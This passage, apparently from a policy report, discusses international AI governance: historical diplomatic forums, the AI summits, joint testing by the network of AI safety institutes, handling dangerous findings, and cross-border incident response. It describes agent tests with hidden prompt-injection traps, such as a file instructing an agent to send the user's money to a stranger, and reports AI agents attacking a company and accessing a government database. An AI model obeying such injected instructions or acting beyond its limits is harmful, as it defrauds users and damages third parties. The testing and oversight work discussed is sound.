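Belgium was one of its successes. In 1830 the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king. France might have taken the territory, and the eastern monarchies might have sent troops to help the king. Instead, ambassadors of the five powers met in London under the British foreign secretary, recognised Belgian independence and later guaranteed the country's neutrality. The Dutch king did not accept the final terms until 1839, but the powers avoided a war among themselves.

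The ambassadors already lived in London, so they could meet dozens of times without travelling. Embassy officials who specialise in AI could hold the same kind of continuous conference today, in any capital where the main governments are represented, so a forum need not be an annual summit.

None of the five powers fought another between 1815 and the start of the Crimean War in 1853. Their conferences helped keep the peace, but the powers had also just been through two decades of war, and most of their rulers feared revolution more than they feared one another.

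The Concert decayed because its members never agreed on what it was for. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to suppress revolutions in other countries, and British governments refused to help. Later, leaders who wanted to unify Italy and Germany found that they could gain more by fighting first and negotiating afterwards. Vabulas and Snidal date the Concert's end to 1856 but note that some historians prefer 1822 or 1823. It was over by July 1914 at the latest, when Austria-Hungary and Germany turned down a British proposal for a conference on the crisis that led to the First World War.

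Nobody had a duty to attend such a conference or the authority to call one. A secretary-general could have issued the invitation, but the governments that refused it already understood the proposal. An obligation to meet before using force might have bought time, though a government set on war could have broken it. The equivalent for AI would be a standing promise that any member may call an urgent meeting and the others will attend within a fixed period, such as 24 hours. This would require an up-to-date list of telephone numbers but no staff.

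### A conference that acquired a staff

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) included both sides of the Cold War. In 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a set of political promises on borders, military contacts, trade and human rights. The Act was not a treaty and created no secretariat. Governments reviewed the promises at long follow-up meetings, which each host country supported.

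One of these meetings, in Madrid, lasted from 1980 to 1983. The delegations kept returning despite martial law in Poland and the Soviet shooting-down of a South Korean airliner. They agreed to hold a conference in Stockholm on measures to make surprise attack less likely. In 1986 the states there agreed to announce large military exercises at least 42 days in advance and to allow on-the-ground inspections by other members, which they could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year.

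So a forum without a secretariat produced inspections, because the members' own officers carried them out. Verification therefore does not always need an international staff. The timing, however, owed a great deal to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. Years of meetings had not made him willing to agree, but they had produced a detailed proposal by the time he was.

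The CSCE gained a small secretariat in 1990, along with a conflict prevention centre and an office for elections. In 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Vabulas and Snidal count it among the forums that gained both a treaty and a staff, but its members have never ratified a founding treaty.

The staff could do work that diplomats at a conference could not, such as observing elections from the campaign to the count and running long missions in Bosnia, Kosovo and elsewhere. A High Commissioner on National Minorities worked quietly on disputes over citizenship and language, including those affecting Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia. In March 2014, within weeks of Russia's seizure of Crimea, all the members agreed to send unarmed monitors to Ukraine. For eight years the monitors published regular reports on ceasefire violations in the east, which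 gave other governments an account that came from neither army.

Their mandate still depended on consensus. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and refused to extend the mandate at the end of March, so the mission closed. Russian-backed forces detained several of its Ukrainian employees. In 2023 Russia blocked Estonia from chairing the OSCE the following year, and members settled on Malta only weeks before the term began. For several years after 2021, members could not agree on an annual budget, so the staff worked on provisional funds.

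Adding a secretariat had not changed which members could block a decision. In 1992, members had adopted a narrow exception that let them act without the consent of a state that was grossly violating its commitments, and they had used it against Yugoslavia. It would not have helped here, because Belarus could have objected on Russia's behalf. A different exception did help. Under a 1991 procedure, groups of members can send experts to investigate human rights violations without a consensus. In March 2022, 45 states used it to examine what was happening in Ukraine, and the experts reported the next month.

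Governments designing an AI forum could copy this second exception. While relations are tolerable, members would agree that a minority may start an inquiry into a serious incident at its own expense. The accused government could refuse to cooperate but could not prevent a report. It is doubtful that China or the United States would agree to this in advance, since each can easily imagine being the accused.

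### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. France took part even though it had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A body open only to treaty members would have excluded France, an important exporter.

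The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and no secretariat. Japan's mission in Vienna acts as its point of contact, circulating documents and helping with meetings. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the common guidelines through its own export laws.

After publishing their first guidelines in 1978, the members did not hold another full meeting until 1991. During part of this period, Iraq bought machine tools and other equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and inspectors discovered how far its nuclear work had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 the suppliers adopted a second set of guidelines for this dual-use equipment and tightened the conditions for selling nuclear materials and reactors. The gap shows that governments can easily let a forum lapse and revive it, but may miss purchases like Iraq's in the meantime. A permanent staff might have noticed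 them earlier, but only if exporters had reported them.

Members of the group also warn each other about exports they have refused. If a member refuses to license a dual-use export, it tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This keeps buyers from going from country to country until one approves the sale. AI institutes could use a similar rule. If a dangerous test result led one government to ask a developer to hold back a model, other governments would ask why before approving it.

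Consensus has worked both for and against powerful members. In 2008 the United States asked the group to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted but gave in under heavy pressure. When India applied to join in 2016, however, China blocked it despite American support, objecting that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Small states have the same formal right to object as large ones, but find it much harder to use.

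Under consensus, there is also nobody to settle what the guidelines mean, so members can agree on a precise list of goods and still disagree about the exceptions. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that a deal made before it joined covered them. Other members disagreed, but China went ahead.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits are the closest existing equivalent to these forums. A different government has hosted each summit, each host has chosen a different emphasis, and the series has no permanent staff.

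| Summit | Host's emphasis | Who signed the main statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public benefit and sustainability | About 60 signatories, including China; the United States and Britain declined |
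| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | 86 countries at first, including the United States and China |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Innovation and trust | |

The Paris summit took place three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summit series 15 months earlier because of the dangers of frontier models, gave different reasons for not signing. Its government said that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

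Both countries rejoined the signatories in New Delhi. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, names Iran and Russia among the others. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives a higher count, saying the United States joined 91 countries and organisations. The declaration probably drew broad support partly because it asked for so little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments and pointed to several voluntary initiatives. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive turn from AI's hazards towards spreading its benefits.

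This supports the premise that states join sooner when they give nothing up, but it also shows that a government can get rivals to sign almost anything by removing whatever they dislike. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of how far they agree on testing.

The host can change the subject even before its own summit begins. When Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in February 2026 that Geneva would host the next summit, he said it would concentrate on AI and international law and on common global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) shows that by August his government had settled on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". International law may still feature, but governments that dislike global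 rules can accept the later theme more easily.

The summits have been flexible about subjects but not about dates. The gaps between them have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. No summit was due between February 2026 and June 2027, a period in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company and accessed an Australian government database. The participants could have called an extra meeting, but nobody had the job of proposing one. The UN Security Council, whose members keep diplomats in New York all year, took up the matter instead.

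Most of the commitments that lasted had staff and funding behind them. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the international report on AI safety, which Britain funds and staffs. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. The cooperation between AI safety institutes that governments launched in Seoul also continued, because the institutes had their own employees and budgets.

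Follow-up on the companies' promises was weaker. In Seoul, 16 AI developers agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Several published theirs in the last few days before the deadline, which suggests that a summit date can put pressure on companies. Others missed it. Governments published no joint assessment in Paris of which companies had complied, so outside researchers kept track. NATO's three ministers wanted a secretary general to keep this kind of record.

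India obtained two further voluntary commitments from Indian and foreign developers, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). If Swiss officials open the Geneva summit with a public account of what happened to the promises from Seoul and New Delhi, they will show that a host can provide one without a secretariat. They have some incentive to try, since the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said Switzerland wants to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports.

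### Chairs, memory and the strongest member

Supporters of forums answer the problem of changing hosts mainly with examples from the G7 and G20. Each leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who negotiates with the other sherpas throughout the year. Vabulas and Snidal note that the G8's sherpas followed strict customs although no legal agreement required them to. The G20 also has a troika of the previous, current and next chairs, who work together. If the same officials stay in their posts and keep good files, they can remember what was agreed nearly as well as a secretariat could.

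The AI summits have begun to do something similar. France invited India to co-chair the Paris meeting a year before India's own. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Swiss officials prepared with India and plan to work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. Governments could make this cooperation a rule and require every host to report on its predecessor's commitments. This would cost little, and funding would be less uncertain than for a shared office because each host pays for its own meeting.

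Officials below the leaders also provide continuity. Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance* describes how governments combine informal organisations at the top with networks of specialists who deal directly with one another. For AI, the institutes could form the specialist network. Their staff would remember technical details better than diplomats would, but they could not make political promises, and the institutes might lose their funding when a government changed.

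These methods depend on each chair respecting the custom. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and said it would not invite South Africa to the meetings it would chair in 2026. South Africa, as the previous chair, would normally have belonged to the troika. The G20 had no secretariat that could invite South Africa despite the US refusal, and the other members had no rule they could enforce.

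The G20 also has less need for its own staff because its members can use the staff of other organisations. In *Concert Governance*, Hagebölling (2021) compares the G7 and G20 to the Concert of Europe and argues that they steer much of today's international cooperation. In finance, they can do this by giving tasks to the International Monetary Fund and other bodies that employ economists. No comparable organisation exists for frontier AI. The sherpas of an AI forum could remember that governments had asked for a joint test, but they would have to rely on the national institutes to run it.

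Whether informality favours the strongest member is less clear than critics suggest. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that outsiders saw the G8 as a place where large states settled matters in private and presented everyone else with the result. But they point out that powerful states also write formal rules to suit themselves, as the United States did when it obtained a veto over major decisions at the Inter-American Development Bank. Weaker states have used informal groups too. The Group of 77 held up votes at a UN trade body until its demands were met. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* argues that rising powers use such groups to bargain for a larger share of influence, while established powers use them to preserve their privileges.

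The New Delhi summit had some of both. India, a developing country, chose the agenda and got the United States and China to sign the same text. On the sidelines, it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply that Fortune describes as aimed at countering China's AI efforts. A neutral staff could not have prevented that deal, but it could have given the smaller delegations their own briefing on the main text, so that they did not have to rely on what the large ones told them.

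## Testing models together and sharing the results

The staff of the national AI safety institutes would carry out most of what an AI summit could agree on testing. Ten governments have linked their institutes in a network that has run three joint tests since 2024 without hiring its own staff. Those tests mostly used models that anyone could download, and the results were safe to publish. Unreleased models and dangerous results are harder to share, and governments have mostly handled them through bilateral arrangements. In 2026 the American government showed how easily it could interrupt such an arrangement.

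### Ten members and no common staff

Governments agreed to create the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list has not changed since. In the network's mission statement (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations.

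The United States was the Network's first chair. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, said in a 2024 fact sheet on the launch that members would work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways to interpret results, and sharing information with a wider group of countries. The members still had to decide how to govern the Network and how often to meet.

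Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but they did not put it into a common fund. About a third was to come from the American aid agency USAID. Two months later, the next administration began to dismantle the agency, and the other members had no say in the decision.

### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
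|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Six unnamed models, two of them as graders |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Subjects | Academic knowledge, invented answers, multilingual ability | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, bypassing safeguards, hacking | Agents that leak information or commit fraud, hacking |

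In the first exercise, a pilot, experts from the three leading institutes met weekly and tested Meta's Llama model on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members admitted that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. This mattered little because the aim was to practise running a test together. The members learned that small differences in method can change the results.

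For the second exercise, members produced 6,000 new translated prompts. Singapore ran the language tests, another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automatic grades looked broadly similar across languages, but that the human reviewers disagreed with them in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain separately tested Mistral Large on hacking. It ran the model ten times on each of 40 practical tasks in two languages and on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark.

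The third exercise is the most relevant to current models because it tested agents. In the part that Singapore led, Seah, Zheng and colleagues gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading a file (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Some tasks were plainly criminal, like finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of tweets to post that included a password. A safe agent would refuse the criminal tasks, ignore the hidden instruction and leave out the password.

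The larger model behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. In the previous exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, some scores reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and subjects, so their scores are only roughly comparable. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool, so a low score partly reflects incompetence.

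The differences between languages deserve little weight. The larger model's average pass rate was about 46 per cent, and at that rate a test of 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Each model also attempted each task only once.

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models the same tests and then varied the settings. Raising the randomness of the answers made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. But faults in the test computers occurred in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. An institute that overlooked such faults could understate a model's capabilities.

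### From choosing a model to releasing the results

The members mostly chose open-weight models for their joint tests, so they avoided having to ask many developers for permission. To test a model before its release, they would need to know it was coming, and the developer's own government usually knows first.

Testers also need access to the models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared the results. The two governments arranged this with Anthropic, outside the Network's own exercises.

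Much of the work in the third exercise was agreeing on the test. Members had to translate computer code as well as questions, and if they translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. They also disagreed about what counted as harm, for example whether it is unsafe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues advise settling such questions before the test, since the answers determine whether an agent that completes the task has passed or failed.

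Members have run tests in two ways. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone on its own software, Moonshot. For the hacking tests, three members each ran the same baseline and then divided up the variations. In the pilot, the hacking testers had spent time comparing records in different formats. They saved much of that time in the second exercise by all using Inspect, a British program, from the start, so shared software can evidently do some of a secretariat's work.

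Members compare judgements as well as numbers when they reconcile results. In the third exercise, some agents began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for partly complying, while some AI graders passed them because they had not finished the crime. Overall, the two AI graders disagreed with humans on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks. They were more lenient than the humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. Singapore led the analysis, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its English grades.

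Last, the members decide who sees the results. In the third exercise, they published the scores but withheld the models' names. Leaving out the names probably makes it easier for developers to cooperate, but a government that reads the report cannot tell whether its own officials are using the agent that failed about three-quarters of the tasks.

| Step | Is agreement enough? | What a standing staff could add |
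|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Yes, once it is public | A calendar of coming releases, if developers supply one |
| Obtaining access | No, the developer must consent and its government must not object | A standard contract |
| Agreeing the test and scoring | Yes, for a single exercise | Secret questions, kept up to date between releases |
| Running the test | Yes, if members have testers and computers | Help for members without them |
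| Reconciling results | Usually | A neutral judge when a result could cost a company money |
| Deciding who sees them | Only if they are harmless | One custodian who applies the same rule to everyone |

A permanent staff seems most useful for managing the secret test questions, because someone has to guard them and replace them as models improve. One national institute could do this for the others, but if its country also had a leading developer, the other members might suspect it of helping that company prepare for the tests.

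### What the members have put in writing

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a role in shaping the members' work on measurement and mentions no authority over them.

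Two months later the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Few specialists would object to these points. The five open questions were more revealing, because they included what information testers should share.

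In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers existing tests that a computer can grade. The guide recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows testers to prompt each model differently to see the best it can do. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guide and still get different scores for the same model.

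The guide leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Governments that worry about weapons or runaway agents need guidance on these topics most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network's members plan to turn to agents next, but it mentions no fourth testing exercise.

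The documents show that ten governments can agree on methods without a secretariat, although they took about 20 months to finish a guide to the simplest kind of test. A full-time staff might have written it faster, but could not have made the members agree on the harder subjects, some of which researchers have not settled either.

### Has the United States withdrawn?

Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that this has made the Network's coordinating role increasingly nominal. If so, the Network has lost the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

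Rost's evidence for this is thin. Rost cites only one source for the withdrawal, a statement by the AI Now Institute, a research group, on the 2025 renaming of Britain's institute.

The Network's own records give the claim some support. The United States helped lead the first exercise and contributed comments and analysis on hacking to the second. The full report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), and the report on the third exercise both name the other nine members as participants.

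But American officials were in Vancouver in July 2025 when the members published the third exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry (2025). (Kenya, by contrast, contributed tasks to the exercise but is not on the department's list of attendees.) The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that the points agreed there reflected much of the American institute's work. The July guide likewise builds on an American one. The United States therefore seems to have stopped taking part in the tests but kept a strong influence on the guidance, so "withdrew" is too strong a word. NIST says it participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian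 influence".

### The secretariat that the Network did not create

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* how the members could organise themselves. The researchers wanted to relieve the British and American institutes, which were informally doing most of the organising. The members have adopted little of the plan.

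| Proposal in 2024 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small secretariat with permanent British and American seats and one to three rotating ones | Britain coordinates the Network |
| Core, associate and observer members | The same ten members, with no announced tiers |
| China as an associate, or Chinese institutions as observers | No Chinese member |
| Companies as observers, in selected working groups | Companies join some discussions at meetings |
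| No access to unreleased models through the Network | No published exercise reports such access |

The proposed secretariat would have consisted of representatives of member institutes from three to five governments. Because they would not have answered jointly to all ten governments, it would have worked more like a steering committee than a neutral staff. Adan and colleagues intended this because they thought an independent centre of power would be premature.

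Under their plan, core members would vote and see everything, associates would join working groups and see selected material, and observers would contribute to particular projects. This would have let China join some discussions without receiving sensitive results. If the Chinese government was unacceptable even as an associate, they suggested admitting Chinese organizations such as the Shanghai AI Lab instead, which had already built a widely used testing platform.

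The proposal on China was probably too optimistic even in 2024, and it is harder to imagine today, because the American institute gives countering authoritarian influence as a reason for taking part. Without China, the Network can test Chinese open-weight models only after their release.

Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, for reasons that still apply. Some members have weaker computer security than others, and developers might share less with any institute if they expected it to pass the results on. They also suggested that developers cooperated with the American and British institutes largely because they operated in those countries and felt pressure from the governments there. The Network cannot put similar pressure on developers.

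### Britain's access to American models

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, so both claims rest on the Telegraph's account alone.

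If the account is right, the best-resourced institute in the Network was at risk of losing its most important access because of an informal request from another member's government. Developers give Britain their models voluntarily, and an American company that has to choose between the wishes of the US and British governments will usually side with its own.

A secretariat probably could not have prevented this. The request went to companies, and an international staff would have had no authority over them. If American officials feared leaks, an office with employees from ten countries would have worried them more than a British institute with long-standing intelligence ties to the United States. If they wanted more control over who sees American technology, a secretariat would have been one more foreign body to keep out. The secretariat's director could have protested, which might have hastened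 the reversal or made it harder by turning a quiet request into a public quarrel.

It might have helped more if the American government had promised in writing to give other members notice and reasons before interfering with their access. Such a promise needs no staff, although a determined president could break it.

Members could also test on each other's behalf. While Britain was shut out, the American institute could have run British tests and sent back the scores. Britain would have had to share its secret questions and trust the Americans to run the tests properly, and the two institutes would have needed compatible software. The Network's work on formats and scoring would be valuable for this kind of testing.

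The American government had already imposed a broader restriction in June 2026, when a directive cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. An international secretariat would be especially vulnerable to such a rule, since most of its employees would be foreigners wherever it was based. Its founders could negotiate an exemption, but the government that granted it could also cancel it. Once testers have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can cut off their access to it.

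### Findings that are dangerous to share

Even with secure access, testers face a dilemma when they find something serious. Suppose an institute discovers a series of prompts that gets a model to plan a working attack on the control systems of water plants. Saying nothing leaves other countries' plants exposed, but sending those countries the prompts spreads the attack. The institute can tell the developer, who may be able to block the prompts, but that does not help if the model is open-weight and people are already running their own copies.

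According to UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" for dangerous details. Testers would withhold questions on hacking or on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and working methods for defeating safeguards. This is sensible advice for publications, but other governments may need some of the details withheld from the public, and different parts of a finding carry different risks.

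| What the finder shares | What another government can do with it | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the general kind of danger | Question the developer and alert its own agencies | Which model to try |
| How much skill and equipment a user would need | Judge how urgent the danger is | Whether an attempt is worthwhile |
| The test questions and scoring rules | Run the same test on other models | Which steps the testers consider critical |
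| The prompts and the model's full answers | Confirm the finding and block that method | The method itself |

A government can do a good deal with the first two rows if it believes the finder. It needs the last two if it doubts the finding, so distrust leads governments to ask for the most dangerous material. Friendly governments can often act on a summary, but rivals would seldom believe each other's summaries.

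Adan and colleagues point out that techniques for bringing out a model's hidden abilities help other institutes test properly, but may also help a rival build stronger systems. An institute may therefore keep its best methods to itself, and its partners will then underestimate what the same model can do.

### Pairs, a pool or publication

If every pair of members exchanged findings directly, a network of n members would need n(n − 1)/2 links. Ten members would need 45 links, each with its own confidentiality agreement, but only ten if they exchanged findings through a central staff. Twenty members would need 190 links, or 20 through a central staff.

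Fewer than 45 links are needed at present, because most members have no secrets of this kind to send. If only the American and British institutes regularly examined unreleased models, 17 links would be enough, with one between the two institutes and eight from each to the other members. Some of these links already exist, because Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States exchange intelligence. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive methods only among institutes with such relationships.

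When governments share test results in pairs, each can choose what to give each partner. The American and British institutes could share results on Claude without first convincing eight other governments that the terms were fair. But a member with few close partners may never hear of a danger, and nobody is responsible for noticing that it was left out.

A central pool would treat members more equally and save a lot of negotiation, but it would do less to protect secrets. Suppose each office holding a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If all ten members hold it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent, whether they received it over ten links or 45. If a central staff also keeps a copy, the chance rises to 10.5 per cent. If only the finder and the central staff hold it, the chance is about 2 per cent. The risk depends on the number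 of copies, so a pool is safer only if its staff can keep secrets from members. A break-in at a central office could also expose every member's findings at once.

The third option is to publish methods and leave each government to do its own testing. This needs no links, and it is more or less what the Network does now. It also reaches countries outside the Network, including China. But a government can apply a published method only to models it can obtain, usually after release, and developers can train their models on published questions. Publishing methods works well for general advice and for tests whose contents are harmless.

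### How nuclear inspectors handle secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept secrets from its own members for decades. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency must ask for as little information as it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises without taking them away. Only agency staff who need the information for their work may see it. The agency may report specific facts to its governing board where necessary, but may not pass a plant's secrets to other governments. It can publish summaries of a state's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the state agrees. States may also reject individual inspectors.

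Inspectors can sometimes reach a conclusion without seeing what is being kept secret. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, Brazil and the inspectors agreed on checks that left the centrifuges partly covered. The inspectors could do their job by tracking the uranium that went in and came out.

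Testers could work in a similar way. A developer would let them examine a model on the developer's own computers, and they would leave with the scores but without the prompts or a copy of the model. The secretariat would tell other members that the test had taken place and whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. This arrangement would suit a promise to test every frontier model before release, because the other governments would mainly want to know whether the developer had kept that promise.

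A confidential verdict on an AI model would be less credible than one on uranium. Rost points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure nuclear material, while an AI test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Two competent testers may also reach different verdicts because one found better prompts. To make a confidential verdict credible, the secretariat might have to let a second team repeat the test under the same rules, but a developer about to release a product may not want to wait.

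The nuclear rules are also a poor fit for warnings. Most governments need to know only whether nuclear material is missing, not the design of the plant it came from. But a government whose water plants are at risk needs enough of the finding to protect them, so a staff that could never pass on details would be of limited use. The same applies to incident reports, because the warning often consists of those details.

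A closer parallel is Libya, which turned out to have designs for a nuclear warhead when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA sealed the documents and let only a few people with weapons expertise examine them, so that nobody new would learn the designs from the investigation. An AI secretariat could likewise ask specialists who already knew how to make a pathogen to check a dangerous biological finding. They could then tell other governments what to guard against without explaining how to make the pathogen.

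Even strict confidentiality rules do not stop governments from leaking. The IAEA sends its confidential reports on Iran to its board members, and journalists often have them within hours. An AI secretariat should assume that anything it sends to all ten members may become public.

Adan and colleagues look to finance for a channel that could carry more sensitive material, and cite the Financial Action Task Force as a model for secure exchange between national units that investigate suspicious payments. But most of those exchanges run through a separate body, the Egmont Group, which has a small secretariat and a secure messaging system. A unit sends a request to the partner it chooses, and the partner decides how much to reveal. Ten AI institutes could join such a system with ten connections, and any of the 45 pairs could exchange material. The staff would run the system and vet new members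 without needing to read the messages.

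## Responding to an AI incident across borders

Institutes that exchange test results can usually wait a few days for a reply. A government whose computers are under attack from an AI agent may have only hours, and may not know who runs the agent. The slow part of the response determines whether regular meetings are enough or governments need a direct line or night staff.

### Five stages of a response

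First, someone has to detect that an AI system has caused harm or exceeded its limits. Someone who knows then has to notify the governments at risk. Those governments confirm what happened and whose system did it. They act together, for example by blocking the system or repairing the flaw it used, and later review what went wrong. The stages overlap in practice, since a government may have to block a system before it knows where the system came from.

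| Stage | Regular meeting | Incident channel | Round-the-clock staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No, though members can agree who should watch for what | No | Partly, by searching public reports and asking questions |
| Notification | Only if a meeting happens to be due | Yes, once one of the governments knows | Yes, and to all members at once |
| Confirmation | Too late for the first days | Carries questions and answers, which the other side may not believe | Can compare the records of developer and victim, if both hand them over |
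| Joint action | Can agree plans in advance | Yes, between the governments it connects | Can coordinate many governments but not command them |
| Review | Yes | No | Yes, and can keep the record |

Governments have decades of experience with notification in particular, mostly from nuclear accidents, epidemics and the Cold War.

### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials found no leak of their own and asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials first denied that anything had happened, then acknowledged the accident that evening in a statement of a few sentences.

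Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. A state that has an accident must immediately tell the countries that the radiation might reach, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The agency passes the alert on to other governments. Each member names a point of contact that answers at any hour, and the agency now runs an emergency centre that is also always reachable.

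The negotiators could work quickly partly because they asked little of governments. The duty applies only to a release that could affect safety in another country, and the state that had the accident decides whether it could. The agency can neither order a government to report nor send inspectors to find out. Japan reported the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but about a week later the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for fuller information.

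Sometimes nobody reports an incident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The IAEA asked its members about it, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russian officials denied that their plant was responsible. The agency's staff could collect measurements and ask questions, but had no power to compel answers.

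A concealed AI incident would be harder for other countries to detect than a concealed nuclear accident. Radiation sets off instruments in every country it drifts over, while an AI agent leaves traces mainly in the records of its developer and its victims. If the developer doesn't report the incident and the victim doesn't notice it, no third country will be able to detect it as Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident.

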